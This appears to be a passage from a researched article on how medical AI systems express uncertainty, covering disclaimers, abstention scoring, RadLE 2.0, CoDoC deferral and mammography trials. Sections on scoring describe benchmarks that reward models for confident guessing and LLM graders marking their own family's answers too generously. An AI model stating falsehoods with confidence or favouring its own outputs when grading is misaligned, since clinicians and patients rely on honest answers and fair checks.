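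For the patient questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the share kept falling in the later years, which include more models (12.4% in 2023 and 7.5% in 2024). For images, the researchers report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own detailed results, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. Averaging the four 2025 models gives about 10%, which is still a decline from 2023 but a smaller one than reported.

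Like the system in the first section that flags every case, a disclaimer on every answer does not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Dropping it removes a general reminder but no information about the case at hand, so the loss of disclaimers does not necessarily mean that models have become worse at recognising their limits.

Sharma and colleagues found that models added disclaimers more often to images with signs of serious disease. GPT-4 Turbo did so for 52% of the most suspicious mammograms, compared with 34% of all mammograms. The study did not test whether disclaimers were more common on wrong answers, and the seriousness of a finding does not settle this, because a model can easily recognise a serious finding and be wrong about a harmless one. On patient questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines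 and their interactions, where a mistake can also do serious harm.

In the same study, more accurate models used fewer disclaimers on images (a correlation of −0.64). This correlation is across models, so it does not show whether any one model left out the disclaimer when its answer was right.

The counting rule favours boilerplate. It counts "I am an AI and not a doctor" as a disclaimer, although that sentence would fit any answer, but it does not count "This photo is too blurred to judge the edge of the mole, so have a doctor look at it this week", which names the problem and tells the patient what to do. A HealthBench criterion could reward the second sentence. Whether readers pay attention to either sentence is a separate question.

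### Can a language model mark these answers?

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to mark answers because physicians can't mark thousands of them each time a company changes its model. OpenAI found that this grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. But a grader that agrees well with physicians on average can still mark caution poorly. *JADE* (2026) tested another automatic grading method on HealthBench and got mixed results for hedging and context seeking, which it attributes to the subjective judgement involved.

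A grader may also fail to recognise its own limits. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine language models mark answers to 3,800 German exam-style questions. Five older or smaller models had written the answers. The graders could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

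| Grader | Agreement with the physicians' majority (Cohen's kappa) | Abstained, easiest questions | Abstained, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.71 | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.62 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.44 | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 5.3% | 7.5% |

(Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The physicians' abstention rates are medians.)

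The two models that agreed most closely with the physicians each graded 19,000 answers without abstaining. The two that abstained most often were the least reliable graders. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the majority almost as well as a typical physician did, but this doesn't show that it had little reason to abstain. The agreement figures come from a core set of 200 questions and leave out any answer on which the physicians reached no majority, which is where a grader would have most reason to abstain.

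Four of the five models that marked their own answers also marked them too generously, 8 to 16 percentage points higher than graders from other model families did. Newer GPT models likewise favoured the answers of an older one. This matters for HealthBench, where an OpenAI model marks the answers of OpenAI's models. HealthBench's criteria are more specific than a general verdict of "correct", which should leave less room for bias. But whether an answer expresses the right amount of doubt is partly a matter of opinion, so a grader's own habits are more likely to affect that score than one for something easy to check, such as whether the answer tells someone to call an ambulance.

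## How should "I don't know" be scored against a wrong answer?

HealthBench rewards caution only where one of its criteria requires it. Many medical benchmarks use a cruder system that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 800 of 1,000 four-option questions and has no idea about the other 200. If it abstains on those, its accuracy is 80%. If it guesses at random, it will get 50 of them right on average, which raises its accuracy to 85% but also adds 150 wrong answers.

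*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of scoring helps explain why language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, which favours versions that guess. Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy.

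### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues start from a threshold t, the chance of being right above which a model should answer. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). For a model whose answer has a chance p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right and for one that is 95% likely.

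| Threshold t | Loss for a wrong answer | Expected score, p = 0.60 | Expected score, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the loss at 0.75 as 2.) The model should give both answers when t is 0.5, but only the second when t is 0.9. An exam that takes off a third of a point for each wrong answer to a four-option question sets t at 0.25. Random guessing then gains nothing on average, but answering on a weak hunch still raises the expected score.

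This is Chow's rule on a different scale. In the earlier example, where an error counts 20 times as heavily as a clinician's review, t is 0.95 and a wrong answer loses 19 points.

Other versions of the rule lead to the same decisions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − t for a right answer and deducts t for a wrong one, so an answer's expected score is p − t. But the choice of scale matters when an evaluator averages scores over several thresholds. On Kalai and colleagues' scale, a wrong answer loses nine times as much at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.5, so the strictest threshold can dominate the average.

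### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

A model cannot adjust to an unstated penalty, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the penalty rose, but when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, every model's total was negative, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

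The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. With a stated penalty, it raised the score of every model.

However, a high abstention rate does not prove that a model is following the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 general-knowledge questions. With t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen.

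With the extra line, the abstention rate was already 93% at t = 0.5, so it had little room to rise. Without the line, it had plenty of room to rise but fell by 5.5 points. An evaluator who tried only one threshold could easily have mistaken the effect of the wording for a response to the penalty.

Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. A program took each model's estimate of the probability that its answer was right, corrected it using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the corrected estimate exceeded t. Coverage was 46% at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The method worked less well when the correction came from a different set of questions. In one such test at t = 0.75, the models scored worse than if they had abstained on every question.

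### RadLE 2.0: radiologists and 16 models under one rule

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India compiled Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a set of difficult scans. The first version had 50 cases and measured accuracy. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% right, compared with 45% for trainee radiologists and 83% for qualified ones. Two months earlier, the best model had scored 30%.

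The second version, from mid-2026, has 200 cases. The model rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may say "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a right answer with high confidence earns full points, an equally confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best of the 16 models scored 758. A different model led on each of the lab's three measures.

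| Measure | What it rewards | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted score | Right answers given with confidence, less confident errors | Claude Fable 5 |
| Accuracy | Right answers | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Handover readiness | Reliable answers, coverage and deferral of uncertain cases | Muse Spark 1.1 |

The strongest models were nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so the wider gap on the confidence-weighted score probably reflects how the models handled cases they could not diagnose. The lab says several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open models and those built for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and the lab plans to keep adding models to the test.

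The maximum of 2,000 points for 200 cases is 10 points per case. If a wrong answer at the highest confidence loses the same 10 points, the expected score at that confidence is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1), where p is the probability of being right. This is positive whenever p exceeds 0.5, so RadLE's penalty at the highest confidence is equivalent to t = 0.5, which is lenient for a medical diagnosis. A reader who claimed the highest confidence on every case could match the best model by being right on 69% of cases, and the radiologists by being right on 75%.

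### Why equal gains and losses encourage overclaiming

Suppose a benchmark lets a model choose a confidence level for each answer. A right answer earns c points and a wrong one loses c, with c higher at higher levels, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score for answering is c(2p − 1). The best choice is therefore the highest level when p is above one half and "I don't know" when it is below. A model that is 60% sure, for example, can expect 2 points at the 10-point level but only 1 at the 5-point level. Since there is never a reason to choose an intermediate level, a model trained to maximise its score would report the same confidence at 60% as at 99%.

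Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, on which lower is better, is one example. If a model is 60% likely to be right and reports 60% confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it reports 100% confidence, its expected score worsens to 0.40.

A benchmark with a few confidence levels can also reward honest reporting, as long as the losses grow faster than the gains. The invented scale below does this.

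| Confidence level | Right | Wrong | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | below 50% |
| 1 | +5 | −5 | 50–70% |
| 2 | +8 | −12 | 70–80% |
| 3 | +10 | −20 | 80–90% |
| 4 | +11 | −29 | above 90% |

Each step up adds another bet under the penalty rule, with t set to 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and then 0.9. For instance, moving from level 3 to level 4 gains 1 more point if the answer is right and loses 9 more if it is wrong, so it is worth doing only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

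The Decoder does not give the exact points for RadLE's intermediate levels, so it is unclear whether they are ever worth choosing. If a lower level earned 8 points for a right answer and lost 2 for a wrong one, it would be better than the top level for any p between 20% and 80%. The lab has announced a full scientific paper.

Moon notes that proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, are mixtures of penalty rules with different thresholds. At threshold t, one version of the penalty rule gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". A model that reports confidence q answers at every threshold below q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns q − q²/2 if it is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. If its probability of being right is p, its expected score is pq − q²/2, which is highest when q equals p. If B is the Brier score for an answer, the averaged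 score is (1 − B)/2 when the answer is right and −B/2 when it is wrong.

Using the Brier score therefore means choosing how heavily to weigh different errors, though nobody has to state that choice. The score gives a 10% confidence threshold for answering the same weight as a 90% one, and hardly any clinic would want answers that are only 10% likely to be right.

### Who should set the penalty?

The penalty for a wrong answer can determine which system scores highest. The three imaginary systems below were each given 100 cases. Each system's score is its number of right answers minus the penalty for each wrong one.

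| System | Right / wrong / declined | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every case | 84 / 16 / 0 | 84 | 68 | 36 | −60 |
| Declines 20 | 75 / 5 / 20 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| Declines 50 | 49 / 1 / 50 | 49 | 48 | 46 | 40 |

The system that answers every case scores highest up to a penalty of about 0.8 for a wrong answer, and the one that declines half scores highest above 6.5. When a benchmark reports a single score, its designers have already chosen the penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed AA-Omniscience, a general-knowledge test of 6,000 questions scored from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, which implies a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues object that the resulting 50% confidence threshold for answering does not suit every purpose, because the harm from an error depends on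 the setting. For example, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

In medicine, the trade-off is often between missed disease and unnecessary appointments. In the German retinal screening study by Poschkamp and colleagues, IDx-DR missed 11 fewer severe cases than RetCAD on its maker's settings, but led to 531 more referrals. On these figures, IDx-DR is preferable only if missing one severe case is worse than making about 48 extra referrals, though some of the extra referrals were for patients with milder disease who still needed one. A region with a year-long wait for an ophthalmologist might reasonably decide differently from a city with spare appointments.

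A single penalty also deducts the same points for a missed cancer as for a false alarm. With the unequal harms from the earlier cancer example, a wrong "no cancer" would lose 19 points on Kalai and colleagues' scale, and a wrong "cancer" would lose only 1.

Doctors seem to make a similar distinction. *AI calls the bluff* describes a radiologist who classified breast lesions as benign or malignant and got 65% right. The radiologist's most common error was calling a benign lesion malignant, with 25 cases, and average confidence was lowest for those answers. The researchers suggest that the radiologist chose "malignant" when in doubt. Accuracy counts each of those 25 errors as heavily as a missed cancer, although that caution may have been sensible.

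The people who will bear the consequences, such as a hospital's clinicians and patients, are better placed to set the penalty for a wrong answer than a benchmark's designers or a system's developer. They should set it before they see the results. Otherwise, they could pick the penalty that favours the product they already prefer. Benchmarks can help by publishing the number of right, wrong and declined answers, with missed disease and false alarms counted separately, so that anyone can apply a different penalty.

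### How well do doctors know when they are wrong?

Doctors are often overconfident too. *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* cites evidence of this from dermatology, pathology, radiology, internal medicine and dementia care. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew news report, describes a 2026 study from the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in Israel. In the study, 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians judged whether bone X-rays, from a set of 48 of varying difficulty, showed a tumour or normal bone. The researchers analysed 2,806 decisions. On the hardest cases, about 37% of the answers were right, while average confidence was about 80%.

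With only two possible answers, 37% is worse than chance, so these images must have misled people. If the researchers defined the hardest cases by how many participants got them wrong, that would partly explain the low accuracy but not the high confidence. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, clinicians who were 80% sure would expect to gain 0.6 points per answer. At 37% accuracy, they would lose 0.26 points on average, so they would have done better to abstain.

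Other studies suggest that doctors' confidence does carry some information. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma*, a European study of skin images, high-confidence diagnoses were right 76–80% of the time, with little difference between more and less experienced doctors. Under the penalty rule, those answers would earn between 0.04 and 0.20 points each at t = 0.75, but would lose a point or more each at t = 0.9, the strictest threshold. The four frontier models also scored below zero at that threshold on SimpleQA, but the tasks were very different and the models had been told the penalty.

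Studies of doctors also vary in what they measure. *Family medicine residents' skill levels in emergency chest X-ray interpretation* reports a correlation of 0.39 between physicians' confidence and their overall scores, meaning that more confident physicians tended to score higher. It does not show whether individual physicians were less confident about the X-rays they misread, which a colleague would need to know when deciding whether to check a reading.

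RadLE 2.0 avoids some of these difficulties because the radiologists and the models read the same cases under the same scoring rule. The radiologists scored higher than the models, but earned slightly less than half of the available points. They may also have been at a disadvantage, because in their normal work they can ask for another scan or consult a colleague when they are unsure.

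## Do people decide better when a system flags doubt?

When a system answers "I don't know" in a clinic, a clinician still has to decide the case and can also be wrong. Benchmarks miss this because they end the case at the system's answer, so evaluators need to measure the joint result of system and clinician. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) reports that most studies test algorithms on their own.

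If clinicians decide every deferred case and leave the system's own answers as they are, then

total error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × clinicians' error rate on deferred cases

Cases that give a system low confidence may also be hard for clinicians, so the clinicians' average error rate may be too low an estimate for deferred cases. Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 cases, gets 2% of those wrong, and defers the other 200 to clinicians, who get 8% of all cases wrong on average. If the clinicians get 20% of the deferred cases wrong, the total error is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. Using their 8% average instead would give 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%.

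Whether deferral was worthwhile depends on how the system would have done on the same 200 cases. The table uses an assumed system error rate of 30% on those cases.

| Who decides | Errors in the 800 | Errors in the 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians decide every case | 40 | 40 | 80 (8.0%) |
| The system decides every case | 16 | 60 | 76 (7.6%) |
| The system defers the 200 | 16 | 40 | 56 (5.6%) |

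Here the combination does better than either alone. If the system would have got only 15% of the 200 deferred cases wrong, it would have made 46 errors in total by answering everything, and deferral would have added 10. Deferral reduces errors only when the recipient does better on the deferred cases than the system would have.

### How CoDoC learns when to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that, unlike a confidence threshold, accounts for how well clinicians do on the same cases. CoDoC works with any diagnostic AI that gives a confidence score, and leaves that AI unchanged. Google researchers led the work, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023.

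1. The developer collects past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.
2. For each level of the score, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right, separately for patients with and without the disease.
3. It finds the range of scores in which clinicians did better.
4. It defers new patients whose scores fall in that range and uses the AI's answer for everyone else.

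The third step needs a way to weigh missed disease against false alarms. At any given score,

advantage of deferring = λ × a × (clinicians' sensitivity − AI's sensitivity) + (1 − λ) × b × (clinicians' specificity − AI's specificity)

where a and b are the shares of patients with and without the disease who get that score, and λ is the weight on finding disease. Suppose that 4% of women with breast cancer and 1% of women without it score near 0.4, which the AI classes as "no cancer". At that score, the AI misses every cancer and clears every healthy woman, while clinicians find 60% of the cancers and clear 90% of the healthy women. With λ at 0.5, the advantage is 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0115. This is above zero, so CoDoC defers.

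With few past cases, these estimates vary widely from one score to the next, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. Smoothing helped when there were fewer than about 1,000 cases. With large datasets, a simple search for the best thresholds gave nearly identical results.

The main test used the mammograms of 25,856 women in English screening centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, with a third opinion if needed. The table shows the CoDoC settings meant to reduce false alarms.

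| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Deferring to double reading cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. It also reduced false alarms, by 25% according to the abstract or about 20% when calculated from the specificities. CoDoC had no information about age, yet it deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI had lower specificity than the readers.

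The version that deferred to a single reader is less convincing. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading at 15% of one reader's workload, but at the setting in the table it would have found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. In their statistical tests, a result could fall up to 5 percentage points short, or about 20 of the 414 cancers, and still count as no worse.

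The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays at tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, to decide who needed a sputum test. Deferring some patients to a radiologist raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the systems but brought no clear gain for the two most accurate. To find out whether any confidence-based rule could have helped those two, the researchers trained CoDoC on the same cases used to test it and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the AI alone. The radiologists were less accurate overall than all five systems.

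All of these results come from simulations. When CoDoC deferred a case, the simulation used what a radiologist had written years earlier, when that radiologist was reading every case. A radiologist who receives only the doubtful cases may read them differently, for example with more suspicion.

### Mammography: from simulated referral to trials

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated a similar division of work in German screening. The AI made the decision on the mammograms it was most confident were normal or suspicious, and referred the rest to a radiologist. The results come from two screening sites that contributed no training data.

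| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI with referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the radiologist on both measures when it read every mammogram, but better on the cases where it was confident. It classed 63% of mammograms as normal without a radiologist. However, screening had found every cancer in the data, so the study cannot show how the AI would handle cancers that both human readers missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists accept every confident AI result, right or wrong. In practice, they would see a prefilled normal report or a warning, and could overrule the AI. The AI company Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

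A later Dutch simulation by Sarah Verboom and colleagues gave the AI a separate measure of its uncertainty. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports the results. The researchers used half of 41,469 examinations to set thresholds and the other half to test them. The system classed the AI's reading as certain for 38% of examinations, and two radiologists read the rest. Per 1,000 women, it recalled 23.6 for further tests and found 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 under ordinary double reading. The AI missed one screen-detected cancer in a reading classed as certain.

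Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, which used a different AI system, shows that dense tissue also makes mammograms harder for radiologists.

| | Non-dense breasts | Heterogeneously dense breasts |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists: sensitivity / specificity | 77.8% / 86.5% | 75.8% / 77.9% |
| AI: sensitivity / specificity | 77.8% / 96.1% | 63.6% / 93.6% |

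If this AI deferred every woman in the right-hand column, the radiologists would probably find more cancers, though the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. They would also raise more than three times as many false alarms. At the cancer rate in that study, that would be roughly 800 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

Other simulations route women by their risk of cancer instead of the AI's uncertainty. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* tested 11 ways of combining AI and radiologists on 122,969 Norwegian examinations. When radiologists read only the half with the higher AI scores, detection fell from 0.61% to 0.60% of women. When they read only those with the very highest score, it fell to 0.53%, or about 80 fewer cancers per 100,000 women, with about 2,000 fewer recalls. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner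 in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a newer Norwegian analysis of 30,724 examinations, in which AI triage could cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

Researchers are also studying AI in randomised trials. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) summarises a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, in which radiologists using AI had 44% fewer examinations to read and found 29% more cancers, with no more false alarms. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with 700,000 women at 30 UK sites that is testing whether AI can replace the second reader. These trials test AI as a reader, so even a good result would not show how much an uncertainty flag adds. The hospital study of COMPOSER, the sepsis system, has the same limitation.

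### What do readers do with a displayed doubt?

Nobody in the simulations saw a flag. Reader studies show people a flag and record what they decide, but usually with selected cases and decisions that don't affect real patients.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers interpreted 100 chest cases with suggestions from a language model. GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions, was right in 76% of cases, and GPT-4o, working from the images, in 27%. Readers tended to use the suggestions better when the model was more confident, with an odds ratio of 3.82, which would raise a 50% chance of using a suggestion well to 79%.

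The models' confident suggestions may have been right more often, and readers need less skill to use a right suggestion well, so it does not follow that displaying confidence improves decisions. Better explanations from the models made readers less likely to reject right suggestions but raised the odds of accepting wrong ones by 71%. In one case, GPT misidentified a chest wall mass as a synovial sarcoma and gave a persuasive explanation, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

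A study presented at the RSNA conference in December 2026 comes closer to testing a flag. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes software that classifies mammogram results as reliably positive, reliably negative or uncertain. When a result is uncertain, the software advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement.

| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
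|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three zones | 95.0% | 94.6% |

(Negative predictive value is the share of "no cancer" readings that are right. The article's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%.)

The gain is large, but the test differed greatly from ordinary screening. A negative predictive value as low as 66% implies that roughly half the cases were cancers, whereas in screening fewer than one in 100 are. The study may also have been small, since the three sensitivities are all multiples of one sixtieth, as they would be if three readers had each seen 20 cancers. Specificity and overall AUC did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so some of the extra sensitivity could reflect readers being more willing to call a case suspicious. Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School, one of the researchers, says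 that larger reader studies are needed.

People can also overlook a flag. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, which would have encouraged agreement, and the study had no comparison without scores.

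### Does the wording of doubt matter?

A chatbot has to express its doubt in words, and small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
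| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People trusted a plain answer with no claim to certainty ("I would answer it's") more than one containing "pretty sure". A model that leaves out its doubts will therefore look fairly confident by default.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, a preregistered experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions with the help of a language model. When the model's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and were right more often. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to fewer people accepting wrong answers, although some still did. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

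Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found no such gain in a later study, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups, also of 48, each saw uncertainty shown in a different way, as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

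| Display | Agreed with the model | Own answer right |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed accuracy. Shaded words increased participants' agreement with the model. Scores for each step reduced how often participants clicked a source link, from 56% of questions with no uncertainty shown to 32%. Participants may have treated the detailed scores as a substitute for looking things up.

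Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores were part of the problem, because language models are often overconfident when wrong. They deliberately did not select answers for having good uncertainty estimates. A display cannot help people find errors that its scores fail to mark, so a hospital should check that the scores rate wrong answers as less certain than correct ones before it spends money on the display. Both experiments also tested members of the public, who have less knowledge than clinicians to fall back on when a system flags doubt.

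### Workload, delay and false reassurance

Simulations often present deferral as a way to reduce work. In liver-cancer screening, *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* found that the best of four strategies reduced radiologists' workload by 54.5%. But such figures are based on the number of images, not the time spent reading them. The cases left for radiologists are likely to be the slow ones, so Verboom's 38% reduction in examinations may save much less than 38% of the time. RSNA reports that she wants further research on this, ideally a prospective trial.

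Deferral can also create a queue. If a clinic receives 1,000 cases a week, its system defers 200 and its doctors have time to review 150, the backlog grows by 50 cases a week. After ten weeks it reaches 500, and a newly deferred patient waits more than three weeks. The formula for total error does not include the harm from these delays.

Doctors may ignore flags if there are too many. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) note the high rate of false alarms from older mammography software and the long reading times that came with it. If only 2% of flags are correct, as in the earlier example of rare out-of-scope scans, a doctor who checks 50 flagged cases will find about one correct flag and may reasonably stop checking.

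Total errors rise when doctors ignore flags. In the 1,000-case example, suppose the system shows a provisional answer with a flag instead of deferring, and doctors review only half of the 200 flagged cases. They make 20 errors on the 100 they review, and 30 of the 100 provisional answers they don't review are wrong. With the 16 errors in unflagged cases, the total is 66 (6.6%), compared with 56 if doctors review all the flagged cases. Automatically sending flagged cases to doctors avoids this problem but requires them to review all 200.

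The absence of a flag can mislead people too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered cases first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 65% of the time. Suppose a doctor saw the model's 16 unflagged errors from the example and would have answered 12 of those cases correctly alone. At the study's rate, the doctor would switch to the wrong answer in about four of those 12. The number could be higher if clinicians treat an unflagged answer as already checked.

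Evaluators can measure false reassurance directly, as the share of patients with a serious condition whom the system calls low-risk. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* measured it for a dangerous complication of bleeding around the brain. A language model gave less false reassurance than intensive care specialists, but only because it called fewer patients low-risk overall, including those who never developed the complication. Evaluators therefore also need to report how many patients without the condition a system calls low-risk.

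### Should a system answer more often where no clinician is available?

Every calculation so far assumes that a deferred patient sees a clinician. Where clinicians are scarce, many may not. Suppose that a share s of deferred patients is seen, that clinicians get 20% of those wrong, and that everyone else goes without a correct diagnosis. The error rate among deferred patients is then

0.2 × s + (1 − s)

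If a system would be wrong about 30% of the patients it defers, clinicians would be wrong about 20% of those they see, and every unseen patient counts as an error, then deferral has the lower error rate only when clinicians see more than 87.5% of deferred patients. If they see half, the error rate is 60%, twice what the system would have had on the same patients. A deferral threshold that suits a well-staffed hospital could therefore leave patients in a remote clinic worse off.

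The Dhaka results give this argument some support. The radiologists there were less accurate than the AI, and the two best systems did about as well without them. The task also suited an automatic answer, because a false alarm led to a sputum test rather than directly to treatment.

A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. It can start a dangerous treatment, or persuade a sick patient not to make a long journey to hospital. If no answer does 1 unit of harm, a wrong answer does w units, and half of the deferred patients are seen, then deferring does 0.5 × 0.2 × w + 0.5 units of harm on average and answering does 0.3 × w. The two are equal when w is 2.5, so the system should still defer if a wrong answer does more than 2.5 times as much harm as no answer, even though half of the deferred patients will see nobody.

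The 30% may also be too optimistic. Places with few clinicians have often contributed little training data, and systems tend to be less accurate, and their confidence scores less reliable, on patients unlike those they were trained on. With nobody to review the answers, errors could go unnoticed for a long time. The case for answering more often is therefore strongest when developers have tested the system on local patients and a positive answer leads to a cheap confirmatory test. It is weakest for irreversible treatments and for telling a patient that nothing is wrong.

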